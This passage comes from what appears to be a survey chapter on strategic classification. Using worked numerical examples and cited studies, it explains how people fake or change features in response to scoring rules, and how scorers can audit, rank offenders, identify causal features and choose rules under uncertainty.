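An audit compares the record with the attribute itself. Suppose the university checks the real grades of some randomly chosen applicants from each weight group and finds that transcripts overstate grades by an average of 1.5 steps at a weight of 1 and 3 steps at a weight of 2. Subtracting these amounts from the recorded averages shows that real grades rose by 0.5 steps, so the true effect is 0.25 divided by 0.5, or 0.5.

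The university doesn't have to audit every applicant, because it already has the recorded grades and needs only the average overstatement. If overstatement varies between applicants with a standard deviation of 1, auditing 400 applicants in each group leaves a standard error of about 0.07 in the final estimate, in addition to the usual error from variation in success.

If the audits show that real grades didn't change at all, the university can't calculate an effect, because it would be dividing zero by zero. But it will know that the original estimate of 0 came from faking and wasn't evidence against grades. It could then announce that it will verify every transcript, so that applicants have to study to get a better score, and run the comparison again.

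An audit has to check the step where the faking happens. Asking a school to confirm its marks would expose a forged transcript, but not a teacher who marked too generously. The university should also wait until the applications arrive before choosing whom to audit. If it warned some applicants in advance, they would probably fake less than the others, and their transcripts would no longer be typical.

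A second measurement can replace an audit. The university could give a random sample from each group a short supervised test that doesn't count towards admission. Chance errors in the test don't bias the comparison, since they average out within each group. The test has to use the same scale as grades, or one that the university can convert to it using records from before anyone had a reason to fake.

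Asking people again may not work. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia in which Banerjee and co-authors found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey. Someone who has hidden a television from the census has reason to hide it from the next interviewer too, so a second measurement is useful if people can't easily alter it or don't connect it with the score.

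### Finding out who fakes most

Audits are expensive, so a scorer may want to know whom to audit first. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, study this problem for American health insurers. The government uses a public formula that pays private insurers more for members with more diagnoses, and some insurers report diagnoses their members don't have. This practice, called upcoding, costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. The government spent about $100 million on audits in 2023.

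In their model, an insurer chooses what share of its members to report as having a disease. A higher share brings a higher payment, but overstating the true share has a cost that rises more and more steeply as the overstatement grows. This cost is scaled by a deterrence parameter, λ, which differs between insurers. An insurer with a low λ is more willing to overstate. If the payment equals the reported share and the cost is λ times the square of the overstatement, the insurer's best choice is to overstate by 1/(2λ).

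The government sees the reported share but not the true one, so it can't work out λ. λ takes its lowest possible value if the insurer invented every diagnosis, and is infinite if every diagnosis is real. Chang and colleagues prove that any value in between is also consistent with the data. They also give an example in which ranking insurers by their lowest possible λ gets the order wrong.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
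|---|---|---|
| λ | 10 | 30 |
| True share with the disease | 5% | 12% |
| Reported share | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest λ that fits the report | 5 | 3.7 |

Insurer A overstates by 5 points and B by only 1.7, but B looks worse because its members are sicker.

To rank the insurers correctly, we can compare what each would have reported about the same people. If A had B's members, it would report 17% instead of 13.7%. Chang and colleagues prove that the insurer with the higher report in such a comparison always has the lower λ. They can't observe the same person with two insurers at once, so they estimate the missing report from members of the other insurer with the same recorded characteristics. Comparing every pair of insurers this way gives a full ranking.

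The ranking doesn't show how much anyone overstates. In the example, A reports 3.3 points more than B would for the same people, and the government would see the same gap if B were honest and A overstated by 3.3 points. If the government audited B's members and found that 12% of them really have the disease, it could work out that B overstates by 1.7 points and that A would overstate by 5 points for the same members.

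The method assumes that members with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to be ill whichever insurer they have, and that insurers report those characteristics truthfully. An honest insurer can therefore look like a cheat if it attracts sicker people in ways the records don't capture, or if its doctors are better at finding real illnesses. Chang and colleagues found that their method needed fewer audits than competing methods to find the worst offenders in simulated data. In real Medicare claims, its ranking was correlated with the prevalence of for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of driving upcoding. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the insurers at the top of the list committed fraud.

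A university could rank schools in the same way, by comparing the grades they give to similar pupils. A school that teaches unusually well would look like one that marks generously, so the university should audit a high-ranking school before penalising it.

If the university also wants to use these audits to correct its estimate of the effect of grades, it has to adjust for auditing suspect schools more heavily. Suppose 1,000 applicants come from suspect schools that overstate grades by five steps, and 9,000 come from schools that overstate them by one. The average overstatement across all applicants is 1.4 steps. If the university audits 500 applicants from the first group and 450 from the second, the unweighted average among those audited is 3.1. To recover the true average, it should count each audited applicant from a suspect school as two people and each of the others as 20.

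### Effort that the records miss

Faking can make a causal feature look useless. Unrecorded effort can lead to the opposite error, making a feature with no effect on the outcome look causal. Miller and colleagues give an example in which x causes the outcome y, and y causes z, so z has no effect on y.

Suppose that at the software company, practice (x) builds skill (y), and skilled engineers contribute more to open-source projects (z), but contributing doesn't build skill. The company records contributions but not practice, and adds one point to an engineer's score for each unit of contributions.

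In the example, changing x by a and z by b costs

½·C₁₁·a² + ½·C₂₂·b² + C₁₂·a·b.

Let C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.5. The negative C₁₂ means that practice and contributions are easier to do together than apart, perhaps because an engineer who has been practising writes contributions faster.

| What the engineer does | Points gained | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises contributions by 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
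| Raises contributions by 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Raises contributions by 1 and practice by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second row shows the best an engineer can do without practising, and the third shows the best plan overall. So engineers practise more even though the company doesn't reward practice. Contributions rise by 1, practice by 0.5, and skill by 0.5. This is improvement by Miller and colleagues' definition, although the rule uses only a non-causal feature.

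Now suppose the company assigns the weight on contributions at random, 0 for some engineers and 1 for others. The second group contributes one unit more and has 0.5 units more skill. The company divides the difference in skill by the difference in contributions and concludes that each contribution adds half a unit of skill, although the true effect is zero.

The rule fails as an instrument because it affects skill only through practice, which the company doesn't record. It meets the other conditions, since the weights were random and did change contributions. A third weight wouldn't help, because a weight of 2 doubles contributions, practice and the gain in skill, so the ratio of skill gain to contributions stays the same.

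In this example, the estimate always equals −C₁₂/C₁₁, so it reflects how practising and contributing affect each other. If C₁₂ were +0.5, because time spent contributing left less time to practise, engineers would practise less under the rule and contributions would seem harmful. The method gives the right answer only when C₁₂ is exactly zero.

The best remedy is to record practice. The company could ask a random sample of engineers in each group to keep a diary of their time. If those with the higher weight practise more, it will know that the estimate for contributions includes some effect of practice. If it can record practice for everyone, it can also add a rule that rewards practice alone. Under that rule, practice rises by 1.25, contributions by 0.5 and skill by 1.25. The two rules then give two equations,

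0.5·b₁ + b₂ = 0.5
1.25·b₁ + 0.5·b₂ = 1.25,

where b₁ is the effect of practice and b₂ the effect of contributions. The only solution is (1, 0).

If the company can't observe practice, it can compare engineers in different circumstances. Suppose some have young children, which doubles their C₁₁. They practise only a quarter of a unit for each unit of contributions, so the company would estimate an effect of 0.25 for them and 0.5 for the rest. A single true effect of contributions can't by itself explain both estimates. The difference gives the company a reason to look for something it has missed, but it doesn't prove there is hidden effort, because contributing could really teach some engineers more than others.

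The company can't tell whether contributions cause skill by making it easier to contribute, for example with better tools, and checking whether skill rises too. If better tools lower C₂₂ from 1.25 to 0.75, contributions rise by 2 under the rule, practice by 1 and skill by 1. The ratio of extra skill to extra contributions is still 0.5, because engineers practise alongside their contributions whatever prompted them to contribute. To isolate the effect of contributions, the company would have to raise them without the engineer doing anything, perhaps by having someone else finish the engineer's half-written project.

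The estimate of 0.5 still predicts well what happens when the company puts a weight on contributions, just as the insurer discussed earlier could get safer drivers by rewarding car ownership.

### How people in Kenya responded to real rules

Hidden effort and faking matter when people respond roughly as the theory predicts, but people may also misunderstand the scoring rule, ignore it or respond in the wrong direction. Björkegren and colleagues' phone experiment in Kenya provides some of the best evidence on this, because the researchers measured responses for each behaviour separately and then tested complete scoring rules.

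Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and designed their app to resemble those of digital lenders, which decide on loans by looking at how people use their phones. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid rewards instead. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use from the 1,557 participants. The researchers had registered their plan in 2019, expecting about 1,200 people. One of their aims was to test whether a disclosed rule is easier to game than a hidden one.

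The first stage used the random payments for single behaviours described earlier. Some rates were negative, so a participant might lose money for each call. According to Björkegren and colleagues, responses were roughly proportional to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, although people seemed to respond less to negative rates, for which there were fewer observations. Costs varied between people as well as between behaviours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.

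In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they had a certain trait, such as a high income or a high score on an intelligence test. Some people learned only which trait the app rewarded. Others saw the full formula, for instance that they would lose a shilling for every 10 texts they sent and gain 5 for every 10 calls they made. They also got a calculator with sliders to try out different amounts of each activity.

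The researchers compared standard rules, which they fitted to behaviour from weeks without incentives, with robust rules, which use the measured costs to allow for people's responses. The table gives the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all traits.

| | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rules | $3.71 | $4.13 |

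Disclosure made the standard rules 23% worse, as mentioned earlier (standard error 5.9 percentage points). For the robust rules, Björkegren and colleagues report a loss of 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points), measured by comparing a disclosed robust rule with a hidden standard one. This is the relevant comparison for a lender considering replacing its secret formula with a public one. Compared with hidden robust rules, the loss is about 11%.

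These percentages have changed between drafts. Björkegren and colleagues reported losses of 23% and about 8% in 2020, then 17% and 6% in the next version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023). The October 2025 draft has the 23% and 9.3% above. In every version, disclosure harms the robust rules less than the standard ones, so that conclusion seems fairly safe, but the exact sizes of the losses are less certain. The losses may also be larger than a typical scorer would see. Björkegren and colleagues say in their August 2026 appendix that they chose traits partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed, which favours traits whose rules are easy to game.

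The experiment assumes that the behaviours don't cause the traits, so it can't identify causal features. Even if a participant's extra calls had led to a better job, the researchers would still have compared the prediction with the income reported at the start.

In the experiment, about three quarters of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded when people could see it, but only 38.5% were when they couldn't. In the income challenge, for example, the standard rule rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. People who didn't know this made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, though both changes could be due to chance. Those who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts, though these estimates were also imprecise.

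A secret weight is therefore a poor instrument. Two groups with different hidden weights see the same message, so any difference in their behaviour is due to chance. A university that wants to learn from varying its weights has to publish them.

Mistaken responses don't by themselves ruin the estimate, as long as the scorer measures what people did. Suppose each call raises some outcome by 0.2, and the model predicts that a new rule will lead people to make 10 more calls. They misunderstand the rule and make 5 fewer, so the outcome falls by 1. Dividing the change in the outcome by the observed change in calls gives the correct 0.2, while dividing it by the predicted change gives −0.1.

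Guesses about how people will respond are a poor substitute for measurement. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for a given payment. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. The guesses implied that calls were about 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, but the measured ratio was about 14.

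### When people misjudge the rule

Even people who have read a rule may not respond to it exactly. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that the usual model, which assumes perfectly informed people, is often wrong about what happens when a rule accepts everyone above a cut-off. It predicts that people either move exactly to the cut-off or stay where they are, leaving an empty stretch in the records just below the cut-off and a cluster of people right at it.

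Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, which ran from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required 620 for their best loans, yet the distribution of scores has no jump there. The researchers acknowledge that lenders also used other information and different cut-offs, which would blur a jump. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp are a clearer test, because the site rounds every rating to the nearest half star and a higher rounded rating brings in more customers. Ratings don't cluster at the rounding points either, even though some restaurants post fake reviews. The New York exams did have jumps, but those came from teachers who knew the cut-offs and could set the marks.

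A rough test for faking is to look for a cluster of people just above a cut-off. A cluster suggests that somebody had precise control over the record, which is easier to get by altering the record than by studying for months. Records without a cluster may still be fake, as with the fake restaurant reviews.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model of noisy responses in which each person responds as well as possible to a slightly wrong version of the rule, off by a random error that averages zero. If the real cut-off is 620, one borrower might aim for 612 and fall short, while another aims for 631 and does more than necessary. Across many people, these errors spread the pile of scores at the cut-off into a smooth curve.

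This sort of error can help a scorer who is looking for causes. When grades and cars are tied and everyone has the same quadratic costs, the rule (0.5, 0.5) can leave them tied. Suppose instead that each applicant misjudges each weight by a separate random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the change in each feature responds one for one to the weight the applicant believes it has. Some applicants then raise their grades more than their cars and others do the opposite, which breaks the tie. If the original features and the noise in success both have variance 1, about 580 applicants are enough to estimate each coefficient with a standard error of 0.1.

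The errors can break the tie only if applicants misjudge the weights separately. If they misjudge only how much the score matters overall, the tie remains, as it did when they differed only in gaming ability.

The errors also have to be unrelated to anything else that affects success, which is doubtful in admissions. Suppose half the applicants have a school counsellor who tells them that only grades count, and the other half believe that only cars count. The first half raise their grades by one step, and the second half upgrade their cars by one step. If going to a school with counsellors also directly raises success by 1, the counselled applicants' success is higher by 2 instead of 1. Least squares then gives coefficients of 1.5 for grades and −0.5 for cars, so better cars appear to reduce success.

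Assigning the published weights at random avoids this bias, because each weight group then has the same share of counselled applicants. But the applicants also have to respond to the differences in weights. If the counselled half study and the other half rent cars whatever weights the university publishes, the weight groups will have the same grades, cars and success, and the university will learn nothing from comparing them.

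## Choosing a rule while the causes are uncertain

A university will often have to publish a rule before it knows β exactly. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the university's aim. Shavit and colleagues separate three aims: predicting outcomes after people have responded, raising those outcomes, and estimating β. A rule that is best for one aim can be bad for another.

### One insurer, three rules

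The car insurer from earlier shows the conflict. Rewarding car ownership lowers accident costs by 2 units per customer and rewarding motorcycle licences raises them by 1, even though owning a car has no effect on costs and having the licence lowers them by 1. The difference comes from defensive driving, which the insurer doesn't record and each unit of which lowers costs by 1. The insurer also knows who drives a minivan. Minivan drivers tend to be careful, because many are parents worried about their children, but buying a minivan doesn't make anyone safer.

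Shavit and colleagues describe the conflict in words, and quantifying it requires a few extra assumptions. Suppose that every feature has variance 1, minivans and defensive driving have a correlation of 0.5, and the other features are uncorrelated. Suppose also that half the customers respond to the rule, nobody buys a minivan to get a better score, and the insurer can adjust its constant term. "Extra error" is the squared prediction error beyond what the best rule would have if nobody responded.

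| Aim | Rule (car, minivan, licence) | Extra error | Change in costs avoided per responding customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the old records | (0, 0.5, 1) | 1.00 | −1 |
| Predict after people respond | (0.24, 0.5, 0.64) | 0.29 | −0.16 |
| Raise outcomes, with weights of total length 1 | (0.89, 0, −0.45) | 3.53 | +2.24 |
| Publish the causal coefficients | (0, 0, 1) | 1.25 | −1 |

An insurer that published the true coefficients of its three features would see more accidents and make fairly poor predictions. The minivan is useful only for prediction.

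When the scorer sees every feature that affects the outcome, β is the right choice for prediction and estimation, but not always for raising outcomes. Shavit and colleagues say it satisfies all three aims, but under their own Theorem 1 the best weights for raising outcomes are proportional to Gβ, which match β only if Gβ is a multiple of β. Suppose β = (1, 1) and the second feature is four times as responsive as the first. Publishing (1, 1) raises the outcome by 5, while weights of the same length in the ratio 1 to 4 raise it by 5.8.

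However, the second rule achieves this by making people work harder, which raises their effort costs from 2.5 to 3.8. If people instead have a fixed budget of effort, β is the best rule for raising outcomes too, because anyone who maximizes β·x is maximizing the outcome. Yan and colleagues prove more generally (Proposition 1) that when every feature directly or indirectly causes the outcome and there are no hidden common causes, a single rule based on the direct causes gives both the best predictions and the most improvement.

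### Two sources of prediction error

Shavit and colleagues split the prediction error of a rule into two parts, apart from noise:

E[((w − β)·x)²] + E[((w − β)·Δ)²].

Here x includes the hidden features, which have zero weight in w. The first part is the error the rule would make on people's original features. The second part is its error in predicting how their changes affect the outcome.

For the insurer's first rule, all the extra error comes from the second part, the error from customers' responses. When a customer learns to ride, their score rises by 1 and the accident costs they avoid fall by 1, so the prediction is too high by 2. If the insurer subtracts 1 from every score, its predictions are 1 too high for customers who responded and 1 too low for the others. The second rule has an error of about 0.19 on the original features, but it reduces the error from responses from 1 to about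 0.10.

The two parts add up only if people's changes are unrelated to their original features and the rule was right on average before anyone responded. Suppose a rule overrates half of all applicants by 1 and underrates the other half by 1, and then one half games its score up by 1. Adding the parts gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 whichever half does this. But the average squared error is actually 2.5 if the overrated half games its score, and 0.5 if the underrated half does. A university can't assume that the parts add up if its poorer applicants find it harder to change their features.

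Finding the best rule for prediction is also harder than ordinary regression, because changing the weights changes the data. With quadratic costs, the error is a fourth-degree function of the weights and can have several low points. Shavit and colleagues show how to search for the lowest one when the rule fitted to old records overestimates the benefit of people's responses. An overestimate is easier to correct than an underestimate because the scorer can reduce weights that are too high, whereas correcting an underestimate requires raising each weight by an unknown amount.

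Harris and colleagues use estimates of β and G to find which small change in the weights would reduce the error, assuming that everyone responds equally. In a one-feature simulation, their method reached the best rule, while a method that ignored people's responses moved the weight in the wrong direction. So causal estimates may be useful even to a scorer who only cares about prediction.

### The case for using proxies

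Proxies help when the records leave out a cause. In the earlier example with hidden wealth, success equals grades plus wealth, and a weight of 0.5 on cars halves the squared error from 1 to 0.5. Now let families improve their cars by amounts that are unrelated to wealth and have variance V. The error becomes

0.5 + 0.25·V.

The rule with cars therefore predicts better than the causal rule (1, 0) until V exceeds 2. If every family improves its car by the same amount, V is zero and the university only has to adjust its constant. Differences between people in how much they change a proxy matter more here than the size of the changes.

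Horowitz and Rosenfeld, who study accuracy alone, point out another advantage of proxies. Changing a proxy doesn't change the outcome, so a scorer who knows how people respond can work out the best rule on proxies from the original records. When people change a causal feature, they may move to values for which those records contain few outcomes, and the scorer then has to collect new outcome data. Proxies still lose information when people who started with different features end up looking the same.

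In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2025) asks how to weight features when every change people make to them is gaming. In this model, an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, computes a score, and a lender sees the score but not the features. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, people differ in gaming ability and distort each feature in proportion to its weight.

Ball's main example has two features, each equal to a person's quality plus an independent error. The quality and both errors have variance 1. The standard deviation of gaming ability is 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second. The model gives the following rules for this case.

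| Rule | Weights | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule if nobody games | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.3333 |
| The same rule once people game | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.3951 |
| Refitted until stable | (0.338, 0.285) | 0.3770 |
| Ball's scoring rule | (0.350, 0.273) | 0.3765 |

Under the last rule, someone who could see the features would want weights of about (0.335, 0.289). The bureau underweights the second feature to deter distortion. If it did only that, the scores would vary too little, and the lender would scale them up. So the bureau overweights the first feature until the lender does best by using the score unchanged. A lender who could see both features would put weight back on the second one, and borrowers would game it more.

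Deliberate underweighting matters most for features that are very informative but some people can game much more easily than others. In this example, nearly all the gain comes from refitting, and Ball's rule reduces the remaining error by only about 0.1%. The model assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. This assumption would fail if richer borrowers were both more likely to repay and better able to spread their spending over several credit cards, which improves a credit score without making default less likely.

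Rewarding a proxy can also encourage people to improve the outcome it reflects. In the earlier PhD example, rewarding only recommendation letters achieved about 95% of the possible improvement in research ability when letters responded strongly to ability, and about 10% when they responded weakly. Yan and colleagues show that a rule based on a proxy can also predict well. Suppose ability equals coursework plus other influences with variance 1. A rule based on coursework alone has a squared error of 1. If a letter equals three times ability plus noise with variance 0.09, a rule based on the letter alone has a squared error of 0.01.

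A letter that equals a tenth of ability plus noise with variance 0.0001 predicts just as well, although it provides the weak incentive. So the department can't tell from accuracy which case it is in. It would have to know how easily applicants can get a better letter without becoming better researchers.

### The case for causal features

The causal rule (1, 0) in the wealth example has an error of 1 no matter how families change their cars. The rule with cars may have a smaller error this year but a much larger one next year if a rental company opens near some of the applicants. A scorer who can't observe responses quickly, or who expects costs to change, has good reason to accept the causal rule's larger but steadier error.

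Another argument for β is fairness. Harris and colleagues call two people similar if they start with the same causal features and can change those features equally easily. They prove that β gives similar people similar scores, and that other rules may not. Suppose two applicants have the same grades, the same car and the same ability to study. If a rule gives cars a weight of 0.5, one family responds by improving its car by two steps, while the other can't improve its car at all. The first applicant then scores one point higher, although both students will do equally well.

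This gap grows with the square of the weight, so a small mistake about cars does little harm. At a weight of 0.05, the gap would be only 0.01. Differences in the cars families already own matter relatively more at such low weights, because their contribution shrinks only in proportion to the weight.

Harris and colleagues also say that the unfairness can be arbitrarily large. Their example has n features, half of them non-causal, and the gap between two similar people is at least n/2. But one person's ability to move each non-causal feature also grows in proportion to n. If that ability stayed at 1 per feature, the same weights of 1/√n would give a gap of 0.5 for any n. The basic result doesn't depend on this example, which makes the problem look worse than it would usually be.

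The definition also settles some disputed questions in advance. It allows a lower score for a student who finds it harder to raise grades because of a disadvantaged background, since grades are causal. It also ignores hidden causes of success, so it treats two students with the same grades alike even if family support means one will do much better. Many people would welcome this equal treatment in university admissions, but an insurer that has to cover its costs might not.

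A feature can affect the outcome and still be a poor one to reward. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) give the example of heart disease in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*. Diet affects cholesterol, and cholesterol affects the risk of disease, so both are causal. A doctor may still prefer patients to eat better rather than take drugs with side effects, but a rule that rewards low cholesterol leaves that choice to the patient.

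### When people are unsure what the score rewards

People who respond to a score may also be unsure of the weights or of how one feature affects another. Efthymiou and colleagues model someone who needs to raise a score by a certain amount to pass and looks for the easiest way to be, say, 95% sure of passing. Such people prefer to change features they expect to count for a lot, but avoid those whose contribution they are unsure about.

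Applicants' uncertainty about the weights can undo a well-chosen rule. Suppose a step up in grades is as hard for applicants as a step up in cars, and they want to be 95% sure of passing. They know the weight on cars is exactly 1, but their belief about the weight on grades is normally distributed with a mean of about 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If they knew the weight on grades was 1.5, they would study. But they see a 7% chance that it is zero or negative, so no amount of studying can make them 95% sure of passing, and they all rent cars instead. A university that wants applicants to study should therefore state the weight on grades precisely, even if it keeps some other details vague.

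Uncertainty can also lead people to spread their effort. If each further step in a feature takes the same effort, someone who knows the rule changes only one feature. But if two features each have an expected weight of 2 with an independent standard deviation of 1, an applicant who wants to be 95% sure of gaining one point needs 2.8 steps in one feature, or a total of 1.2 steps split equally between both. Efthymiou and colleagues assume that people at least know which features affect which, but in Kenya many participants who couldn't see the formula changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

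Different groups may know different parts of a rule. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) considers two groups, one that understands the weights on features 1 and 3 and another that understands those on 2 and 3. If all three features are equally useful and equally hard to change, and the groups are the same size, the rule that raises outcomes most has weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2, because only feature 3 motivates both groups. So the best weights for improvement can differ from β even when all features are equally hard to change. Explaining the rule better to both groups might do more good than adjusting the weights.

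### When the score decides who gets help

Some scores determine who receives a treatment, and the causal question is then how much the treatment helps each person. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, imagines a subsidized programme that helps people build credit. The agency wants to admit everyone who would benefit. It predicts the benefit from credit records, which applicants can change, for instance by becoming an authorized user on someone else's credit card. The change may get them admitted without making the programme any more useful to them.

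Suppose applicants find it worthwhile to raise their predicted benefit by up to 0.9. If the agency announces a cut-off of 0, it will admit people whose true benefit is as low as −0.9. If everyone can raise their prediction by 0.9, the agency can announce a cut-off of 0.9 instead and admit exactly the people whose true benefit is at least 0.

When some people find gaming harder than others, no single cut-off works for everyone. In Bong's simulation, the three groups can raise their scores by 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35 through gaming. A cut-off of 0.90 keeps out everyone the programme would harm, but it also turns away members of the last group whose true benefit is positive but below 0.55. The table shows average losses compared with admitting exactly those who would benefit.

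| Policy | Cut-off | Total loss | Part due to harmful treatment | Largest loss in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.168 |
| Greatest total benefit | 0.77 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| No harmful treatment | 0.90 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Smallest worst-group loss | 0.63 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| Separate cut-off for each group | varies | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

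Any of the corrections removes at least 85% of the total loss, so an agency that can't agree on its aim should still raise the cut-off. Separate cut-offs do best by far, but the law may forbid them. In this simulation, Bong assumes the agency knows how costly gaming is. In another, the agency has to estimate that cost from how people responded to the same rule, and the correction still removes about 90% of the loss.

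These results assume pure gaming. If becoming an authorized user also changed how much the programme helped someone, the agency couldn't calculate the cut-off this way. It would first have to find out whether the features in its eligibility rule affect the benefit.

### Choosing with the evidence in hand

A scorer who wants to raise outcomes can tolerate a lot of uncertainty. With quadratic costs and a limit on the overall size of the weights, a rule that points 20 degrees away from the best direction loses only 6% of the possible gain, and one 45 degrees away loses 29%. The scorer needs to know only how much each weight raises outcomes, not β. Faking and hidden effort don't bias estimates of that gain.

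By contrast, someone who wants to know β itself, perhaps to decide whether to pay for extra teaching, needs a precise estimate of every coefficient. A feature that people hardly ever change is a serious problem for that purpose, but it matters little for incentives because rewarding it wouldn't achieve much.

Whether to test first depends on how likely the result is to change the rule. Suppose we know from old records that the coefficients of grades and cars add up to 1, but not how the 1 is divided between them. Cars are four times as responsive as grades, and the rule's weight vector has length 1. The best rule then raises success by 1 if grades are the only cause, and by 4 if cars are.

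Suppose the university thinks there is a 1% chance that cars are the cause. The best rule it could choose without testing then raises success by 0.99 on average, and knowing whether cars are the cause would increase this to 1.03. With 5,000 applicants a year, that knowledge would add about 200 units of success annually. By running the earlier test, with three rules and 200 applicants for each, the university would lose roughly 400 units of improvement, which it would recover about two years after the results came in. If the chance were 10%, the knowledge would add nearly 1,600 units a year, and the test would clearly be worthwhile.

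A cautious university might prefer weights of (0.97, 0.24), which raise success by 0.97 whichever feature is the cause. But these weights are a scaled-up version of the uninformative rule (0.8, 0.2), so the university would never find out which feature causes success.

| Aim | If testing is cheap and quick | If testing is slow or costly | Evidence that should change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict for people who won't respond | Test only whether publication changes behaviour | Use every feature that improves predictions | Features shift after publication |
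| Predict for people who respond | Try small changes in the weights and compare errors after people respond | Refit, and reduce weights on features that some people change far more than others | Audits find faking, or costs change |
| Raise outcomes | Reward one feature at a time and weight each by the gain in outcomes | Weight each feature by the average gain expected from rewarding it | Scores rise but outcomes don't |
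| Estimate β | Vary every weight at random and record all the responses | Report the range of coefficients that fit the data | Signs of faking or unrecorded effort |
| Give similar people similar scores | Estimate β and use it | Leave out features with no plausible effect | People with equal causal features get different scores |
| Decide whom to treat | Measure the benefit and how far people can move their scores | Raise the cut-off by a cautious estimate of that distance | The changes also alter the benefit |

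An organization with two aims can sometimes use a separate score for each. The insurer could base its discounts on the rule that makes people drive more safely, and forecast its costs with another model that includes minivans. Customers would have no reason to game the forecast, because nothing they receive would depend on it. This works less well if competition forces the insurer to charge each customer their expected cost, since prices would then depend on the forecast and customers would respond to it.
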